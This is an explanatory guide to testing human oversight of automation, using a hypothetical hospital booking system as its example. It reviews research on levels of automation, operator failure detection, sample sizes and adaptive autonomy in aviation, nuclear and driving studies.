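| Kind of failure | Hospital example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Complete loss | The software stops, and the screen shows that it has stopped | Booking by hand |
| Plausible wrong advice | The software books an appointment for another patient with the same name | Checking a booking that looks right |
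| Silent degradation | Wrong bookings rise from 2% to 7% with no warning | Noticing a trend |
| Situation outside the design range | A flood closes a clinic, and the software has no way to represent a closure | Recognising the software's limits |

A team that tests only complete loss of the automation will probably overestimate how well people cope with its failures. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), Wickens, Clegg and colleagues gave people a diagnostic aid that worked perfectly several times and then either disappeared or gave wrong advice. Wrong advice reduced people's accuracy much more than losing the aid did.

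A trial needs long sessions if it tests whether people notice an aid silently becoming less reliable. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was initially 75% or 90% reliable. They estimated how far reliability had to fall before half of the participants would report a decline. After 40 screens, the required drop was about 10 percentage points for either aid. After 100 screens, it was 4.6 points for the aid that started at 90% and 2.5 for the one that started at 75%.

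The 2.5-point figure overstates how well participants detected declines, because many of those reports would have been false alarms. According to the same model, a typical participant had about a 31% chance of reporting a decline in the worse aid when none had occurred, compared with about 9% for the better aid. The trial therefore needs some sessions without degradation. These participants also knew they were looking for a decline, so clerks who don't know will probably take longer to notice one.

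To choose test situations outside the design range, the team can start with its own list of what the software cannot do. Hidalgo, Rebensky and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement and Manipulation in Human-Agent Teams*, point out that many brief disturbances take little effort to add to an existing simulation. For example, the team could cut off the supply of patient records for two minutes.

Failures should be equally severe in every condition. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* describes grading failures by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. The hospital could grade its failures by how soon a patient would receive the wrong letter.

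### Step 4: Give each person one surprise

An operator who has seen the automation fail watches it differently afterwards. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, tested this with 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft's life support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and near the end it gave a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong advice, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen one earlier failure.

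An earlier failure can make a later one less surprising, even when the two are of different kinds. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) combined results from 35 flight-simulation studies. Pilots missed 50% of events outside the aircraft that were truly surprising, such as another aircraft on the runway during the last of many uneventful landings. They missed 23% of events that were merely unexpected, such as one that followed the failure of a different system. Surprise also affects how people respond to a problem they have noticed. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* cites a test of 18 pilots, who responded more slowly and made more mistakes when a stall, wind shear or engine failure came as a surprise.

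If each clerk tries all five conditions and meets a failure in each, only the first failure is a surprise. Varying the order between clerks does not solve this, because four-fifths of the results will still come from people who were expecting a failure. Comparing first failures requires a separate group of clerks for each condition.

This restriction does not apply to routine work. Each clerk can do normal sessions in several conditions, in varying order, before a final session with a failure. *How Can I Trust You?* describes a driving study with a similar structure. All 40 participants did a low-risk and a high-risk drive, and then the automation failed early in a third drive for one group and late for the other. This design needs fewer participants, but a clerk who has just spent an hour booking by hand may be unusually ready to take over. For the most important comparison, each clerk should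 therefore use only one condition before the failure.

Participants also must not be able to anticipate the error. Reichenbach and colleagues warned participants that the aid was not perfect, but told them all to expect five half-hour blocks so that nobody could guess when the experiment would end. In a single hospital, a clerk who catches a booking for the wrong patient will tell colleagues about it, so the team can test everyone within a day or two, or use a different but equally difficult error for later groups.

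Some errors are too common to surprise clerks. If the software gets 2% of bookings wrong, a clerk who handles 100 bookings in an ordinary session will see about two mistakes. The team can show each clerk many of these errors to measure how often clerks catch them, and keep the separate groups for a kind of error that clerks have not seen before.

### Step 5: Work out how many people to test

Suppose the team wants to know whether clerks catch their first wrong-patient booking less often with the veto than with approval. It expects 80% of clerks to catch the error with approval, and would want to know if only 50% did so with the veto. A common formula for the number of people in each group is:

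*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two detection rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means a 5% risk of announcing a difference that does not exist. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real. The calculation is:

*n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.25) ÷ 0.09 = 35.7*

The team needs about 36 people per group and should treat that as a minimum, because a version of the formula in *Sample Size for Comparing Two Groups* gives 39, and an adjustment for small samples raises this to 45.

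Many trials use far fewer people. With 12 per group, the expected difference of 0.30 is only 1.62 times its standard error, √(0.41 ÷ 12) = 0.185, and it has to reach 1.96 times to count as significant. The power is then about 37%, so almost two out of three such trials would fail to find that the veto had cut detection from 80% to 50%. *Predicting Pilot Error in NextGen*, by Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, describes the same problem in aviation, where a simulation may involve only 8 to 10 pilots. That is often enough to evaluate routine performance, but not to determine how pilots respond to rare events.

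Testing five conditions with four kinds of failure takes 20 groups, or 720 people at 36 per group. The hospital should test only the failure it fears most and the two designs it is most likely to release, which takes 72 people. It can present the other failures to the same people afterwards, as long as it reports that they had already been surprised by a failure. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 80% versus 70%, takes about 290 people per group.

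A trial with only ten clerks can still expose a problem. If one clerk in five would miss an error, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten will miss it. The team can then fix the screen, but ten clerks are too few to show which design has the higher detection rate.

### Step 6: Choose the measures

**Routine performance** is the number of bookings per hour and remaining errors when the software works normally. It partly measures the software, so it can look excellent even if the clerks contribute nothing.

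**Return-to-manual performance** is how well clerks book by hand after the software has failed. They start with a backlog, so the fair comparison is with manual clerks who suddenly receive the same backlog. Otherwise the team may mistake the effect of the backlog for lost skill.

**Takeover time and quality** are how long a clerk takes to act after a failure and whether the action is right. Clerks who never notice the failure have no takeover time, so they drop out of the average, which can make a bad design look fast. Suppose 18 of 36 clerks stop a wrong booking with the veto, after 10 seconds on average, and 34 of 36 do so with approval, after 20 seconds. The veto has the shorter average time, although half of the clerks using it missed the error. The share of clerks who take the right action within a time limit is a better measure.

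**Frozen-screen questions** measure situation awareness. The best-known method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops the simulation without warning, blanks the screen and asks about the situation. To cover Endsley's three levels, the hospital might ask how many bookings are waiting, why the oldest is still waiting, and which will go out in the next minute. The questions should concern the current situation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues criticized the nuclear study for asking operators which readings were important, because a well-trained operator may know that without having looked at the screen.

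The questions also teach people what to watch. In an experiment by Bailey and colleagues, average scores rose from 50% to 66% and then 77% over three sessions. A freeze shortly before a failure could point the clerk towards it, so the team should ask these questions in sessions without a failure. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance, so good scores do not guarantee good performance.

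**NASA-TLX**, the Task Load Index, is the usual questionnaire for workload. People rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance. They normally do this after the session, so the ratings can hide a short period of high workload. A low rating can also mean that someone overlooked part of the job, as it did for participants who missed the second fire in the Naval Postgraduate School trial.

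**Reliance** is how often people accept what the machine does, and the team should compare it with how often the machine is right. Trust questionnaires can't replace measuring reliance, because they record attitudes rather than behavior. A clerk may trust the software and still check every booking because a manager reads the logs.

The team needs separate acceptance rates for right and wrong bookings, however, because a single rate can hide missed errors. If the software gets 980 of 1,000 bookings right, a clerk who rejects 20 at random has a 98% acceptance rate, which matches the software's reliability, but on average catches fewer than one of the 20 errors. Records of what people opened are also weak evidence that they checked it. In the study by Reichenbach and colleagues, five of the eleven participants who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings that contradicted it.

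### Step 7: Look for common errors in a pilot run

A pilot with a few clerks can reveal faults in the plan while they are still easy to fix. The team then leaves those clerks out of the main trial.

| Error | How it shows in the data | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Novices stand in for experts | Manual scores vary widely, and the weakest people gain most from automation | Require an entry test, and test at least some experts |
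| Practice is too short | Scores rise from session to session in every condition | Continue practice until manual scores level off |
| Nothing fails | The most automated design leads on almost every measure | Add failures of the automation |
| Averages hide rare disasters | The mean is good, but one or two sessions are far worse than the rest | Plot every session and report the worst |
| The team takes preference for performance | The most popular design is not the one with which clerks catch most errors | Report ratings separately from results |

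Students can be acceptable participants if the team trains them for the task. Reichenbach and colleagues gave theirs about four hours of practice on one day and a 45-minute test on the next, and admitted only those who passed. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that experts as well as novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not cure it. It also reports that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, so a trial in which clerks only watch bookings may miss it.

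A team can detect the effects of practice by repeating the manual condition. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, for example, novices searched for mines in two blocks without an automated aid and two with one. Improvement between the manual blocks cannot be due to the aid.

Misjudging the rate of rare disasters is the hardest error to correct, because the pilot run and the main trial may both contain none. If 36 clerks finish without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as 8% per session (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The team has to provoke dangerous situations and rely on other safeguards for those it can't provoke.

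### Step 8: Write the acceptance rule

The National Academies distinguish measures, which are scales such as the share of errors caught, from metrics, which are the thresholds on those scales used to judge a result. The team should set its thresholds before the trial, because afterwards it will be tempted to treat whichever measure favoured the new design as the important one.

The hospital might decide to replace approval with the veto only if all of these are true:

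- Clerks spend at least four hours less on every 1,000 bookings than they do with approval.
- At least 28 of the 36 clerks in the veto group stop their first wrong-patient booking before it goes out.
- No clerk lets through a booking that would postpone an operation.

The threshold of 28 is based on a decision that the true detection rate must be above 60%. If 28 of 36 clerks catch the error, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate starts at about 62%. With 27, it starts at about 59%. A design with a true rate of 80% would pass this part of the rule about 72% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would pass about 2% of the time. If the hospital considers the risk of failing a good design too high, it should test more clerks instead of lowering the threshold.

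A minimum detection rate is a more practical requirement for accepting the veto than a comparison with approval. If the rule required only that detection be "not significantly worse" than with approval, the veto would be easier to accept in a smaller trial. With 12 clerks per group, a fall from 80% to 50% would pass about 63% of the time. To show that the veto's detection rate is at most 10 points lower, when both true rates are 80%, the hospital would need about 250 clerks per group.

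The system-adjusted scheme needs its own condition. It has to outperform the better of the two fixed levels by enough to justify the extra training and testing, and it must pass the same detection test. If the result is unclear, the hospital keeps approval.

The document should also state which participants the team will exclude. Bailey and colleagues excluded four of the 40 participants in each of their experiments because they could not do the tasks adequately. That may be reasonable, but a team that decides whom to exclude after seeing the results can remove the people who make its favourite design look bad. If the hospital changes any part of the rule after seeing the results, it needs a new trial with new clerks, because the original clerks now know how the software fails.

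## What trials of fixed levels have found

Researchers have compared fixed levels of automation since the early 1990s, mostly with students doing laboratory tasks. They have usually found that people do better with more automation while it works. They still dispute whether people do worse with more automation when it fails, and whether a designer can predict this from the level.

### The case for middle levels

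Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. When the program failed, people with poor situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was the change from doing the task to watching it, which suggested that leaving people part of the work would help.

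Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested ten ways of dividing a task between a human and a computer. Their levels differ from Sheridan and Verplank's. Each level assigns monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out to the human, the computer or both. The human monitors alone at level 1, the computer monitors alone at level 10, and they share the monitoring at levels 2 to 9.

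| Level | Generating options | Selecting one | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Human | Computer |
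| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), an earlier report of the work, describes the task. Thirty students watched coloured boxes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned points for eliminating a box and lost points if it reached the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students had to choose which to eliminate.

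Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation handed the task back three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked about the situation.

The best level depended on the measure:

- **Boxes dealt with.** Students dealt with the most at levels 2 and 3, where the computer helped only with carrying out their choices.
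- **Boxes missed.** They missed the fewest at levels 7 and 8, and the most at level 1.
- **Recovery from failure.** They regained control more slowly, and then dealt with fewer boxes, after working at levels 3 and 8.
- **Understanding of the situation.** They understood the state of the task best at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the human did not have to make the selection alone.

Level 3 therefore went from being among the best levels to being among the worst when the automation stopped working. At that level, students lined up boxes in advance for the computer to eliminate. Kaber and Endsley suggest that they were thinking about future boxes and paying too little attention to the present. The lumberjack effect predicts this kind of loss, but here it occurred near the bottom of the scale. The students' good understanding at level 10 also goes against the effect and the earlier navigation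 experiment.

Kaber and Endsley concluded that intermediate levels offer the best combination. Their results support this only loosely, because no single middle level did well on everything, and "intermediate" covers eight of the ten levels. Which part of the task the computer took over explains the results better than the level's position on the scale does. The failures were also frequent enough for students to expect them.

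A 2002 experiment with drones by Ruff and colleagues also supports intermediate levels of automation. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) reports that performance improved most when the drones asked for consent before acting. It suggests that manual control did not reduce operators' workload, while more autonomous drones left operators too little involved. This result resembles the hospital's choice and favours requiring operator approval.

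### Combining 18 experiments

Experiments like these are small and often contradict one another. In 2014, Wickens and colleagues tested the lumberjack effect with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation, and the participants in 14 of them were students.

Few of the original reports gave effect sizes, so the researchers used ranks. For each experiment, they ranked the designs by degree of automation and again by result, and treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, from +1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order).

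Suppose the hospital tests three designs: suggestion, approval and veto. Clerks are significantly faster with the veto than with either of the others, which do not differ significantly. All three pairs of designs differ in automation, but only two pairs differ in speed, and in both the more automated design is faster. Tau is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by a correction for ties:

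*τ = (2 − 0) ÷ √(3 × 2) = 0.82*

The researchers averaged the values of tau across experiments.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, main task | 16 | +.51 | .0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance, main task | 9 | −.34 | .031 |
| Routine performance, secondary task | 8 | +.29 | .042 |
| Return-to-manual performance, secondary task | 3 | 0 | – |
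| Workload ratings | 12 | −.24 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 |

Return-to-manual performance here refers only to how people perform when the automation fails completely. The researchers counted following wrong advice from a working aid as a loss of situation awareness.

The pattern matches the lumberjack effect. With more automation, people performed better in routine conditions and reported somewhat less workload, but they had poorer situation awareness and coped less well with a breakdown. The evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the harm. The p-values come from one-sided tests, which test only for an effect in the expected direction. The more usual two-sided tests would double the p-values, leaving only routine performance on the main task below .05.

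The ranking method also limits what a designer can conclude. A tau of −.34 describes how consistently performance fell, but not how far. A barely significant loss counts as much as a disastrous one, and an experiment with three participants per group counts as much as a large one. If a small experiment fails to detect a real difference, the method scores it as zero. In one experiment, experienced air traffic controllers did somewhat worse with an unreliable aid than by hand, but the difference was not significant (p = .14), so it counted as zero.

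At least one entry in the meta-analysis looks wrong. According to the summary of Endsley and Kaber's experiment, workload was lower when the computer selected the option, which happens mostly at the higher levels of automation. But the meta-analysis lists a tau of +.80 for workload in that experiment, which would mean that workload rose with automation. If the sign should be negative, the average for workload changes from −.24 to −.38, which strengthens the evidence that automation reduces workload.

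The researchers took their results as a reason to doubt that middle levels are best, since every increase in automation seemed to bring some extra risk. But tau cannot detect a best level in the middle. Suppose clerks do equally well with suggestion and veto, but better with approval. Performance then rises from suggestion to approval and falls from approval to veto, so tau is zero, just as it would be if the level made no difference. Endsley and Kaber's ten levels, which had a complicated pattern of recovery, contributed a tau of .03 for return-to-manual performance. The meta-analysis is good evidence for a general trend, but it doesn't settle whether a middle level is best.

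### The boundary between analysing and choosing

In six of the experiments in the meta-analysis, the less automated design only gathered or analysed information, while the more automated one also helped to choose an action. Both sides of the trade-off seemed much stronger in these six, with an average tau of +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance. The researchers proposed that people who choose their own actions remember the situation better and can take over more easily. They advised designers who worry about breakdowns to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

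The figure of −.90 rests on only two experiments. The other four did not measure return-to-manual performance. The two values are −.82 and −1, and the same three researchers ran both experiments. Without them, the average for the remaining seven experiments in the whole meta-analysis is only −.17. (The routine figure has a smaller problem: the six values in the published table average +.74, not +.68.)

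A tau of −1 can also rest on little evidence. If an experiment compares only two designs, its tau can only be +1, 0 or −1, so one significant difference is enough to produce the most extreme score. The researchers looked for the boundary after seeing the data, and some split among 18 experiments was likely to look striking by chance. Their explanation is plausible, and other teams could test it, but the boundary is not established.

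Even if it is real, it would not settle the hospital's main question. The software chooses the appointment in both the approval and veto designs, so both are past the boundary. It matters more for judging urgency, where the team decided that the software would highlight worrying phrases and a nurse would make the decision.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Most of these experiments used tasks that a student could learn in a few hours. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) examined the four that did not rely on students. Two used military personnel, in one case for work outside their expertise, one used air traffic controllers, and one used airline pilots. Results for routine performance ranged from −.82 to +1. Only the experiment with controllers contributed a figure for return-to-manual performance, which was zero.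 The meta-analysis therefore contained almost no evidence about how experts cope with a breakdown at different levels of automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, analysed a 2002 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme based in Norway. Eight crews of licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant and its control room. Software guided them through written procedures at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual.

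Each crew went through four versions of a scenario. Skraaning and Jamieson described its three phases in 2024:

1. The crew tested the system that relieves excess pressure, which took about half an hour and involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One failed, and a relief valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to close a second valve, called a block valve, behind it.
2. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant, such as a leak, made the relief system operate. The crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a loss of coolant and a rapid fall in temperature.
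3. The reactor shut down automatically, which set off the relief system and exposed the stuck valve again.

More automation did not significantly affect how quickly or well crews handled these events, or how much workload they reported. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the effect to complex work.

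In contrast, the operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties as automation increased, according to Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 presentation of the same data. The effect was statistically clear and accounted for about 20% of the variation in ratings. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because operators may have just disliked unfamiliar software. That is possible, but a development team would want to know why experienced operators found a design difficult, even if their performance had not yet suffered.

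### The replies

Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test. They objected that the software had not failed, that the awareness questions tested general knowledge, and that eight crews might be too few to detect a difference. They also noted that the study had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show whether there was a trade-off. They regarded the question as open for complex work.

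In *The Harder They Fall*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) kept to their conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and again found no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They estimated the power of this larger analysis at 94%. That answers much of the complaint about sample size, but power is calculated for a particular effect size, and the analysis could still have missed a smaller effect.

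Their defence of the awareness measure is weaker. At the end of each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers counted how often these ratings agreed with those of experts. Skraaning and Jamieson argue that experienced operators keep such information in mind as they work, and that interrupting them with questions would disturb a realistic scenario. They add that the questionnaire was developed from an eye-tracking method whose scores correlated with an established measure of awareness. But that correlation does not validate the questionnaire itself, and it does not answer the objection about general knowledge. The apparent rise in situation awareness is therefore weak evidence that automation improves it.

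Endsley joined the dispute in 2024 with another objection, that the crews met a stuck valve in every scenario and so were unlikely to be surprised after the first. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the solution was far from obvious. Some crews never found it, and others found it in one scenario and were slow to apply it in the next. This shows that the task stayed difficult, but the crews may still have expected the fault. Comparing first encounters alone would have left only about two crews at each degree of automation.

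The two sides also disagree about what the lumberjack effect means. Skraaning and Jamieson treat it as a universal prediction, which a well-run study can contradict. Endsley takes it to mean that more automation makes out-of-the-loop problems more likely, while other factors, such as a clear display or competing tasks, can raise or lower that likelihood. Endsley's version fits the mixed evidence better, and accident reports show that experienced operators do have these problems. But it is less useful to designers, because if the display and other tasks can cancel the effect, a team cannot infer from the level of automation alone that its operators will cope badly.

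Other simulator studies that Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed do little to settle the question. In one study in France, people carried out procedures more efficiently with automation and did no worse when something failed, but the statistics suggest that only six people took part. The presentation describes them in one place as licensed operators and in another as mostly engineers, working alone.

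In a 2009 study at Halden, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while the operators dealt with faults. Experts searched the records for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop and identified 17 probable cases. After examining them, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. The study was exploratory, however, and covered only high automation.

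The nuclear experiment is a reason not to assume that trained crews will do worse at a higher level of automation. The software never skipped a step or recommended the wrong one, so the experiment did not test whether crews would notice such errors.

### What counts as a failure

Part of this argument is about what counts as an automation failure. Wickens and colleagues did not count the stuck valve as one. But the procedure software could not go on to the next step while the valve was stuck, so the operators lost its help. Endsley, who shared most of the other objections, accepted this as a realistic kind of automation failure.

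Skraaning and Jamieson wanted experimenters to use a wider range of failures, and in 2024 proposed a classification. It has three categories of failure that automation itself brings about:

- **Elementary failures,** in which the automation loses a function, for example because its power supply or a part of its hardware fails.
- **Systemic failures,** in which the parts interact badly, or the automation does what its designers intended in a situation they did not foresee.
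- **Breakdowns in interaction,** in which people cannot tell what the automation is doing, for example because it has entered a hidden mode.

A fourth category covers human and organisational problems, such as poor training.

A systemic failure can be especially hard to notice because the automation may hide it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a gradual engine failure, so the pilots did not notice it. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the pilots regained control.

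Experiments seldom include systemic failures. In one of the fifteen commentaries to which Skraaning and Jamieson replied, Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and matched 93 of them to the classification. Of those 93, 82 had the car enter an unexpected or hidden mode, and only two used a systemic failure.

The two camps largely agree on this point, since none of the commentators defended the usual choice of failures. That choice weakens the evidence for both. The meta-analysis measured recovery from complete breakdowns, which are usually obvious, and the nuclear study used a repeated mechanical fault. Neither included automation that conceals a growing problem, which seems likely to put a person who has stopped following the process at the greatest disadvantage.

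Endsley objected that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the categories, and Skraaning and Jamieson conceded this. There is evidence for a simpler distinction between wrong advice and loss of the aid. In the experiment by Wickens and Clegg described earlier, wrong advice did more harm. Until someone tests the finer categories, a team would do better to choose failures from its own product's known weaknesses than to cover every category.

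### Partial automation in cars

Driving provides more evidence, about half of it from real roads. The engineering association SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (manual) to 5 (full automation). At level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared partial automation (level 2) with manual driving. Of these, 19 were on real roads and 22 in simulators. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the measurements vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A positive number means the measure was higher with partial automation.

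| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from what matters for driving | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Doing other things, such as using a phone | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| – in simulators | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| – on real roads | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

Drivers paid less attention to the road, consistent with the lumberjack effect, but their workload did not fall on average. One possible explanation is that monitoring the car also takes effort. Another, which Vasta and Biondi discuss, is that drivers with too little to do look for other ways to occupy themselves. On this view, automation frees some capacity, which drivers use to look at their phones or the scenery.

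The ratings offer some support for this. When drivers had a second task in both conditions, they rated their workload 0.58 standard deviations lower with automation. Without a second task, the ratings did not differ significantly. But only five studies included a second task, and they differed from the rest in other ways.

The result also depended on how researchers measured workload. On behavioural measures, workload seemed slightly higher with automation (0.13). Nearly all of these measures were reaction times to a signal such as a light or vibration. Slow reactions usually indicate that a driver is busy, but a bored driver may also react slowly, so Vasta and Biondi advise researchers not to rely on reaction times alone.

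The finding about where drivers look is the firmest of the three. It did not differ significantly between simulators and real roads, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign that journals had favoured positive results, as they did for workload and other activities. The large simulator figure for other activities comes from only three samples, and the difference on real roads was not significant. In most of the road studies an experimenter was in the car, which may have discouraged drivers from using their phones.

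These studies cover only part of the lumberjack effect. Vasta and Biondi left out experiments that looked only at takeovers, so their results do not show how well drivers respond when the automation fails. Looking away makes a late response more likely, but the length of the delay depends on where the driver is looking and how much warning the car gives. The comparison covers only two levels, so it cannot show whether a system between them, such as one that controls speed but leaves the steering to the driver, would keep the driver's attention on the road.

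### Whether levels help designers

Some critics have concluded from this record that designers should stop using levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning argued this in a 2018 exchange with David Kaber, who had designed the ten-level experiment with Endsley. Their main complaint is that levels do not predict performance. To forecast how people will perform at each level, a designer would need large amounts of data on human performance under the new system's conditions. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 1985 warning that such data did not exist and probably never would, and say this is still largely true.

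Several airlines tried levels of automation and abandoned them, according to a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Their policies had ranked cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy, but pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, in many combinations that do not form a single order. The airlines therefore changed their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination.

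An oil industry technical group on automated drilling studied two of the best-known scales over five or six meetings. In 2014, one of its members asked a workshop whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had recommended in 2012 that the military abandon its debate over how to define levels of autonomy.

Jamieson and Skraaning had a similar difficulty when they reanalysed a nuclear experiment from 1998. Experts had classified six scenarios as having high or low automation. To check this, Jamieson and Skraaning counted how often and for how long each automatic device had been active, and compared this with the manual work. They could give a scenario almost any classification by changing the formula. A power plant has hundreds of devices that start and stop on their own, and its level of automation depends on how an analyst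 combines their activity.

Kaber accepts that experiments on levels of automation have given inconsistent results and that researchers need to study more realistic work. But according to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber considers the models handy and the best the field can currently offer designers, and wants to make them more detailed. Kaber also notes that an industry has adopted the SAE scale. Endsley also defends the models in *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design* (2018).

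The critics are right that levels of automation predict performance poorly. The meta-analysis supports a modest expectation that routine work will improve and recovery may suffer, but no designer could use it to estimate how many wrong bookings a clerk will miss. More detailed models would need even more data, and Kaber's argument that nothing better exists does not justify trusting a poor forecast. The adoption of the SAE scale shows that companies and regulators find it convenient for sorting products, but it is not evidence that drivers behave as the scale implies. The scale also leaves out features such as automatic emergency braking.

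The critics' other examples support a narrower conclusion than the critics suggest. The airline evidence and the nuclear reanalysis show that a single number cannot describe a cockpit or a power plant, but levels may still be useful for one function at a time, which is how the hospital uses them. The silence at the drilling workshop shows that one group of engineers did not find the scales helpful, but not why.

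The strongest argument for levels is that even a designer who rejects every scale must decide whether the software waits for a person or goes ahead, and levels describe that choice well enough. They do not cover every design decision. Jamieson and Skraaning mention, for instance, whether a plant's crew should deal with one automated agent or many, and whether one operator or the whole crew should communicate with it.

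The hospital should not base its expected detection rate on trials with drones, boxes on a screen or nuclear valves. The 80% and 50% rates it used to plan the number of clerks remain assumptions until clerks have encountered their first wrong booking.

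## What trials of adaptive and adjustable autonomy have found

A fixed level of automation may leave clerks overloaded in some hours and idle in others, so it seems sensible to change the level as the work changes. Experiments on this idea address whether changing the level works better than keeping a well-chosen level fixed, and whether the operator or the system should make the change.

### What a changing level has to beat

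Suppose the hospital adds up the minutes its clerks lose each hour to booking, checking and repairing mistakes. These figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Quiet hour | Busy hour | Day with 6 quiet and 2 busy hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 30 | 60 | 300 |
| Approval | 10 | 40 | 140 |
| Veto | 14 | 24 | 132 |
| Approval when quiet, veto when busy | 10 | 24 | 108 |

Switching saves 192 minutes a day compared with manual work, but using the veto all day would save 168. Changing the level therefore adds only 24 minutes, an eighth of the total. If the veto were also better in quiet hours, switching would add nothing. In a trial that compared switching only with manual work, all 192 minutes would appear to come from adaptation.

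### Giving a task back for ten minutes

Adaptive automation can give people extra help in busy periods, and it can also return a dull task to someone who has stopped paying attention to it.

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports a flight simulation experiment in which participants steered and managed fuel while automation handled the engines. They also had to notice when the automation failed. Everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second of three half-hour sessions. In another group, only people who had been monitoring badly took it over. In the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

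All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten manual minutes, both adaptive groups caught significantly more, even though the automation was running the engines again. The control groups had fixed automation, so this result is evidence on the first question. A simple timetable also improved monitoring, which is encouraging for teams without good sensors.

However, the fixed level in this experiment was a poor choice because it left people with nothing to do on the engine task but watch, which people do badly. They might have stayed attentive without any switching under a fixed design in which the software proposed each engine adjustment and the pilot confirmed it.

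Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn, in *Adaptive Aiding and Adaptive Task Allocation Enhance Human-Machine Interaction*, combined this kind of return with help in busy periods. Their 24 pilots flew a one-hour simulation in which steering was hard for 20 minutes, easy for 20 and hard again for 20, like a take-off, cruise and landing. There were three groups of eight:

- **Well-timed changes.** An altitude hold took over part of the steering in the hard phases, and the pilots monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes in the easy phase.
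- **Badly timed changes.** The altitude hold came on in the easy phase, and the engine task came back to the pilots in the hard ones.
- **No changes.** The pilots always steered by hand, and the engine task was always automated.

The group with well-timed changes did better than the others on all three tasks, reported less workload and caught more engine automation failures. The group with badly timed changes did no better than the group with no changes.

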